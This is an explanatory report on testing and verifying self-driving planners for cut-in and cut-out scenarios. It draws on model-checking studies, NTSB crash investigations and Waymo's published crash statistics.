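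Bosch, a car-parts supplier, and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, later applied model checking to a planner intended for production cars (*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, 2024). They automatically translated more than 1,000 lines of the planner's C++ code into a formal model, combined it with a model of highway traffic, and searched for collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault. In every one-second step, the other cars could each accelerate at up to 6 m/s², brake at up to 8 m/s², and begin or abandon a lane change.

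The search found two faults, one of them in a cut-out scenario. The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. While the nearest car in the ego lane was speeding up and moving out of the lane, the car beyond it braked hard. The planner treated the departing car as the lead vehicle, so the ego vehicle accelerated and hit the braking car.

In the earlier cut-out example, the sensors could not see the stopped car. Here the model assumed perfect sensors, but the planner did not consider the second car. Tracking any fixed number of cars ahead would not solve the problem, because they could all leave the lane and reveal another. The engineers conclude that the ego vehicle has to keep enough distance to brake in the worst case.

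The other fault was a double merge. The ego vehicle was due to move into an empty middle lane but waited two seconds before starting, while a car on the far side began to move into the same lane. The planner monitored only neighbouring lanes and did not cancel the manoeuvre, so the two cars collided. The engineers consider the ego vehicle at least partly to blame, and suggest a more flexible way to cancel lane changes or a wider view of the traffic.

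A rough model can produce collisions that would never happen in reality, so the engineers replayed both cases in a simulator with the complete driving software, which confirmed them. They also let other cars cut in rudely only if the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s². They used the model checker to prove that no other car in the traffic model could force a collision. This rules out the kind of unreasonable driver that O'Kelly and colleagues had to remove by hand, but it also excludes the worst cut-ins from the search.

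The engineers also wrote a simplified planner of about 100 lines with the same two faults. After they corrected it, the model checker proved that it caused no collisions in the model. They say it is unclear what such a proof means for a real car, because the model assumes perfect sensors, a straight road and one-second steps. Computing time is another limit. Finding a collision took about a minute or less with one or two other cars and 20 minutes with ten. The kind of search that can also prove that there are no collisions took 5.7 days with four.

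The table sorts the failures in these tests by their main cause.

| Failure | Cause |
|---|---|
| SANDRA with constant-velocity predictions: 18 collisions in 90 runs, and one in 90 with traffic rules | Assumption |
| Spin planner: 11 of 12 failures, from false gaps and misplaced or non-existent cars | Sensing |
| Spin planner: one spin | Implementation (steering) |
| AVCAD: approaching car rams the ego vehicle at a T-junction | Model of the other driver |
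| AVCAD: ego vehicle fails to yield | Implementation (decision rule) |
| AVCAD: target speed fluctuates on a slip road | Implementation (controller unsuited to the road) |
| AVCAD: rear-end collision on a bend | Implementation (weak controller), with a poor estimate of the gap |
| Bosch and CARIAD: collision after a cut-out | Implementation (second car ignored) |
| Bosch and CARIAD: double merge | Implementation (narrow view, late start and no cancellation) |

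Implementation faults are the most common entry in the table, partly because some tests were designed to find them. AVCAD and the Bosch and CARIAD project searched for faults in planners and limited other drivers to behaviour that a good planner could handle. In the Spin simulations, other cars never changed speed or lane. No collision in the table happened because a driver broke the limits of a set-based prediction, but few of these tests allowed drivers to break them.

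### Generated cut-ins

Close cut-ins are rare in recordings, so a thorough test has to create them. In November 2026, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, described a program that turns ordinary traffic scenes into dangerous ones that the ego vehicle can still survive. For a cut-in, it works as follows:

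1. It starts from a five-second scene in which the ego vehicle's original motion causes no collision.
2. It changes the motion of one other car as little as possible, so that this car cuts in dangerously close to where the ego vehicle would be if it did not react.
3. It keeps the ego vehicle on its original motion until 0.6 seconds after the cut-in becomes observable, which happens once the other car has moved half a metre sideways.
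4. It searches for a response that avoids a collision from then on, and accepts the scene only if it finds one.

The order of these steps matters. When Zeng and colleagues computed the cut-in and the response together, the other car chased the ego vehicle as it tried to get away. In 41 percent of attempts, the other car then hit the position where the ego vehicle would have been without reacting. When they computed the steps in order, this happened in at most 1 percent of attempts. A planner that fails in a scene made this way has therefore missed a chance to avoid the collision. Tests with model drivers showed that this was often not true of scenes from the older test program STRIVE.

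Zeng and colleagues ran two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 generated scenes from each of two collections. The scenes included cut-ins and sudden braking by the lead vehicle, and one collection also had some turning and crossing conflicts. A run counted as a failure if the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road. In scenes based on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city traffic, Diffusion Planner failed in 6 percent of runs, up from 0 percent in the unchanged scenes, and Flow Planner failed in 17 percent, up from 2 percent. In scenes from CommonRoad, Diffusion Planner failed in 13 percent, up from 3 percent, and Flow Planner failed in 18 percent, up from 4 percent.

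Most of these scenes were fairly easy. In all 284 valid scenes from the main comparison of generation methods, the ego vehicle could have avoided a collision by braking in its lane at no more than 2 m/s². Zeng and colleagues therefore made a harder version, in which the other car brakes to a standstill. By the time the ego vehicle is allowed to react, it needs to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the other car, according to a formula that includes a safety margin. The table compares how often the planners failed in the standard and harder versions of the same scenes.

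| Scenes | Diffusion Planner: standard | Harder | Flow Planner: standard | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 cut-ins, nuScenes | 2% | 15% | 9% | 58% |
| 64 with a braking lead vehicle, nuScenes | 8% | 11% | 13% | 42% |
| 82 with a braking lead vehicle, CommonRoad | 9% | 28% | 14% | 57% |

In every failure in the harder cut-ins, the planner's vehicle hit the braking car and was at fault. The planners received the positions of other vehicles directly, so sensing was not the cause. The failures came from the planners themselves and so count as implementation failures, though for a learned planner, implementation means what it learned in training.

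Training on generated scenes helped, mainly when the planner learned from them to keep a larger gap. Zeng and colleagues collected 616 scenes in which Diffusion Planner had failed or come close to another car. After further training on its original data alone, the planner still failed in 36.8 percent of them. Adding generated scenes reduced this to 34.0 percent. When the ego vehicle in those training scenes also kept a gap of 1.5 seconds after the cut-in or braking began, the rate fell to 26.7 percent. The planner also drove more cautiously, and its progress in ordinary scenes, measured relative to the recorded driver, fell by about 4 percentage points. A rival method that taught a similar gap had a similar effect, so the gap mattered more than the way the scenes were made.

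None of the planners that Zeng and colleagues tested has a safety proof. A third planner, which reacts to current traffic and which they used as a reference, failed in 8 percent of the CommonRoad scenes, mostly where simple braking would have been enough. Their scenes would also work for testing verified planners, because each contains a dangerous move and a known way to survive it. Their formal description of cut-outs works in an artificial scene, but they have not yet generated cut-outs from recorded traffic.

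## What do crashes and mileage on public roads show?

Robotaxi fleets now drive far enough in real traffic to give a collision rate, which simulations and short test drives cannot do. That rate depends on the planner, the sensors, the maps, the remote staff and the roads the company chooses. Companies seldom disclose whether their planners have been formally verified. Crash statistics are therefore evidence of how safe the vehicles are in practice, and cannot confirm or refute a proof about the planner. Investigations of single crashes give no rates, but they can show second by second how a vehicle failed.

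### The Culver City crash

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a fire engine was parked diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with its emergency lights on. A Tesla Model S approached in the same lane behind a large SUV or pickup truck. The Tesla's driver had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps either a set speed or a set time gap to the vehicle ahead. The driver was still responsible for watching the road.

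The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's recorded data. The table is based on the NTSB's August 2019 report, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 to 4 s | The Tesla drives at 21 mph (9.4 m/s). The lead vehicle slows, and the gap shrinks from 45 to 33 metres. |
| 4 to 3 s | The lead vehicle moves right to go around the fire engine. |
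| 3 to 0 s | The Tesla detects no lead vehicle and accelerates towards its set speed of 80 mph. |
| 0.49 s | The system detects a stationary object and warns the driver. |
| 0 s | The Tesla hits the fire engine at 30.9 mph (13.8 m/s). |

Neither the driver nor the automatic emergency braking slowed the car. Nobody was injured.

The Tesla had enough room to stop, unlike the ego vehicle in the earlier cut-out example, which could not have stopped even if it had detected the stopped car at once. If the Tesla accelerated evenly over the last three seconds, it was about 35 metres from the fire engine when it began to speed up. A car travelling at 21 mph, with a reaction delay of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², stops in about 21 metres. When the system detected the fire engine, only about 6.6 metres remained, and the car needed 14 metres to stop even with no reaction delay.

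The sensors detected the stationary vehicle late, and the cruise control accelerated as if having no lead vehicle meant the road was clear. The higher speed increased the car's braking distance from 7 to 16 metres. The planner that Bosch and CARIAD checked made a similar mistake when it sped up behind a car that was leaving the lane.

Tesla told the NTSB that its emergency braking required the radar and the camera to agree, and that unusual vehicle shapes could delay that agreement. Tesla also warned in the owner's manual that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle revealed when the car ahead changed lanes. Other manufacturers had the same difficulty. When the European safety programme Euro NCAP tested driver assistance in 2018, several models performed inadequately as they approached stationary vehicles.

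The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, and to an Autopilot design that let the driver disengage from driving. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time.

As far as is known, the Tesla had no verified planner, so the crash is not evidence against any proof. It does show how heavily a proof would depend on the sensors. If a car with the same brakes and a delay of 0.4 seconds could reliably detect a stationary fire engine only from 6.6 metres away, a planner that assumed a phantom vehicle just beyond that range would have to limit the car to 6.8 m/s (15 mph).

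According to Fortune (2019), Tesla responded to the NTSB's findings by saying that people had driven billions of miles with Autopilot, and that drivers using it "remain safer than those operating without assistance". Even if that is true, an average over billions of miles may include very few cut-outs that reveal a stopped vehicle. The comparison also needs to cover the same kinds of road, because Tesla intended Autopilot's steering for highways, whereas people drive without assistance on all roads.

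### Two fatal crashes in 2024

The same sequence has since killed people at higher speeds. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a car ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, a car ahead of another Ford swerved around two stationary cars in the left lane. The Ford hit the first of them at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the second, and both of their drivers died. Data from the two Fords show no braking or steering by either the driver or the system before impact.

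The NTSB concluded that Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle stationary vehicles when the car was travelling at highway speed at night. Speed made the Philadelphia crash much harder to prevent. The car was travelling at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 87 metres from 72.4 mph, compared with 34 metres from 45 mph. The NTSB also found that the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's screen, and that impairment and probable phone use contributed to the Philadelphia crash.

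In all three crashes, a human driver ahead steered around the obstacle, and the assisted car behind continued in its lane. These cases can't show how often this happens, because the NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate. The official crash counts wouldn't give a reliable estimate either. The NTSB found that Ford's data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, and that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where their information came from. It considers the federal data on such crashes probably incomplete.

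### Waymo's crash rates

Crash records are more complete for driverless cars, because their operators must report even minor crashes to the federal government. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US areas. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. The count includes all injury crashes, regardless of fault.

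The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues made the comparison by crash type in a peer-reviewed study of an earlier part of the record.

Some crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. This changes the result only modestly, since without the correction the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and still finds a reduction of 82 percent.

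Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with an expected 58, a reduction of 95 percent. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

The breakdown by type is more relevant to lane changes. The totals in the first row follow from Waymo's published percentages.

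| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Lateral (side to side) | 68 | 12 | −82% |

None of these categories corresponds to cut-ins. If a car cuts in and the two vehicles touch side to side, the crash is lateral. If the car cuts in and then brakes, and the ego vehicle rear-ends it, the crash is front-to-rear. The front-to-rear category also includes collisions with a stopped vehicle after a cut-out, and those in which a human driver rear-ends a Waymo car waiting at a traffic light.

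Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, separated crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. They did this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They read the official description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this measure, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. Most of Waymo's remaining front-to-rear crashes are therefore probably other vehicles hitting its cars. The 40 percent reduction is also reassuring, because a planner that often braked without apparent reason might have made such crashes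 more common.

Teoh and colleagues found 68 percent fewer crashes across all types. Their measure includes crashes without injuries, so the figure does not contradict Waymo's 82 percent. Their study covers fewer miles than Waymo's. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, so the results for individual types are based on few crashes.

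Both studies compare Waymo with the average of all human driving, including driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. UN Regulation No. 157 sets a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers, so it instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The second result is closer to a bad cut-in, because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake.

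### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven too little on freeways to compare. In November 2026, the company stopped carrying passengers on freeways.

Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a June recall after several Waymo cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

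On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department said the cars had repeatedly entered work zones, even after an earlier restriction and corrective steps, and called this an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such pause that year.

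Two recalls followed, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. For the first, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. By the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was keeping the cars off freeways.

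These incidents would not count toward a crash rate. The cars' plans might also have passed a collision check, since a car can keep clear of every vehicle around it while driving in a closed lane. The false assumption in these cases is about the road, but it can also make set-based predictions of other vehicles less reliable, because construction vehicles may not keep to the mapped lanes.

The Highway Patrol incident is more relevant to lane changes. Passing a slow vehicle is normally legal, so a planner that does not recognise a police roadblock may treat it as slow traffic that it can pass. Rivers reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that path too. The other vehicles moved in response to the ego vehicle, which tests with recorded traffic cannot reproduce.

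Neither these recalls nor the June recall concerned a cut-in, a cut-out or a wrong prediction of another vehicle's path. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because a recall requires someone to identify a defect. If another driver cuts in illegally and causes a crash, investigators may find no defect in the automated vehicle.

### Crash rates and proofs

Waymo uses its crash comparison to estimate how its cars have affected road safety so far, not to decide whether a new software version is safe enough to release. For that decision it uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence such as test results. A safety case may include formal proofs, but it doesn't have to.

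A verified plan answers a narrower question: whether a collision is possible while certain assumptions hold. If the proof is correct and covers the whole vehicle, every collision must involve a broken assumption, about other drivers, the sensors, the brakes or something else. The crash rate is then

collisions per mile = broken assumptions per mile × share of these that end in a collision

Two fleets with verified planners could each have 0.67 collisions per million miles for different reasons. In the first, an assumption fails every 100 miles, and about one failure in 15,000 leads to a collision. In the second, an assumption fails every 10,000 miles, and about one failure in 150 leads to a collision. The second fleet loses its guarantee far less often than the first but recovers worse when it does. Engineers would need to widen the assumptions in the first fleet and improve the fallback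 in the second.

Rare faults can also take many miles to appear. If a certain kind of failure never occurred in 271.3 million miles, it could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. This limit holds only if the software and the traffic stay the same, and Waymo combines many software versions in its figures. A version that had driven 10 million miles without the failure could still fail this way as often as once every 3.3 million miles. A proof, by contrast, applies to one version of a planner or its model, and a new version may need a new proof.

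To connect the two kinds of evidence, an operator would have to record more than crashes:

- For each decision, the plan that the vehicle adopted, the limits it assumed for each road user, the result of the check and any use of the fallback.
- Every broken assumption, including those with no consequences.
- Every cut-in and cut-out, with the speeds, the initial gap and the smallest gap afterwards. Without the uneventful ones, nobody can calculate what share of cut-ins ends in a collision.
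- The time from another vehicle's first sideways movement to the ego vehicle's braking, to compare with the reaction delay in the proof.
- The versions of the software and the map.

Waymo's public files list miles by location and crashes by type and outcome. Other researchers can reproduce Waymo's crash rates from these files, but the files omit cut-ins that ended without contact. For driver-assistance systems, the NTSB found in 2026 that no federal rule required manufacturers to record how the automation behaved before a crash.

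Raw sensor data also matter, because a log of detected objects omits whatever the software missed. In the Culver City crash, the camera data were unavailable, and the system did not register the fire engine until half a second before impact. Investigators knew the fire engine had been there earlier only because of evidence from outside the car.
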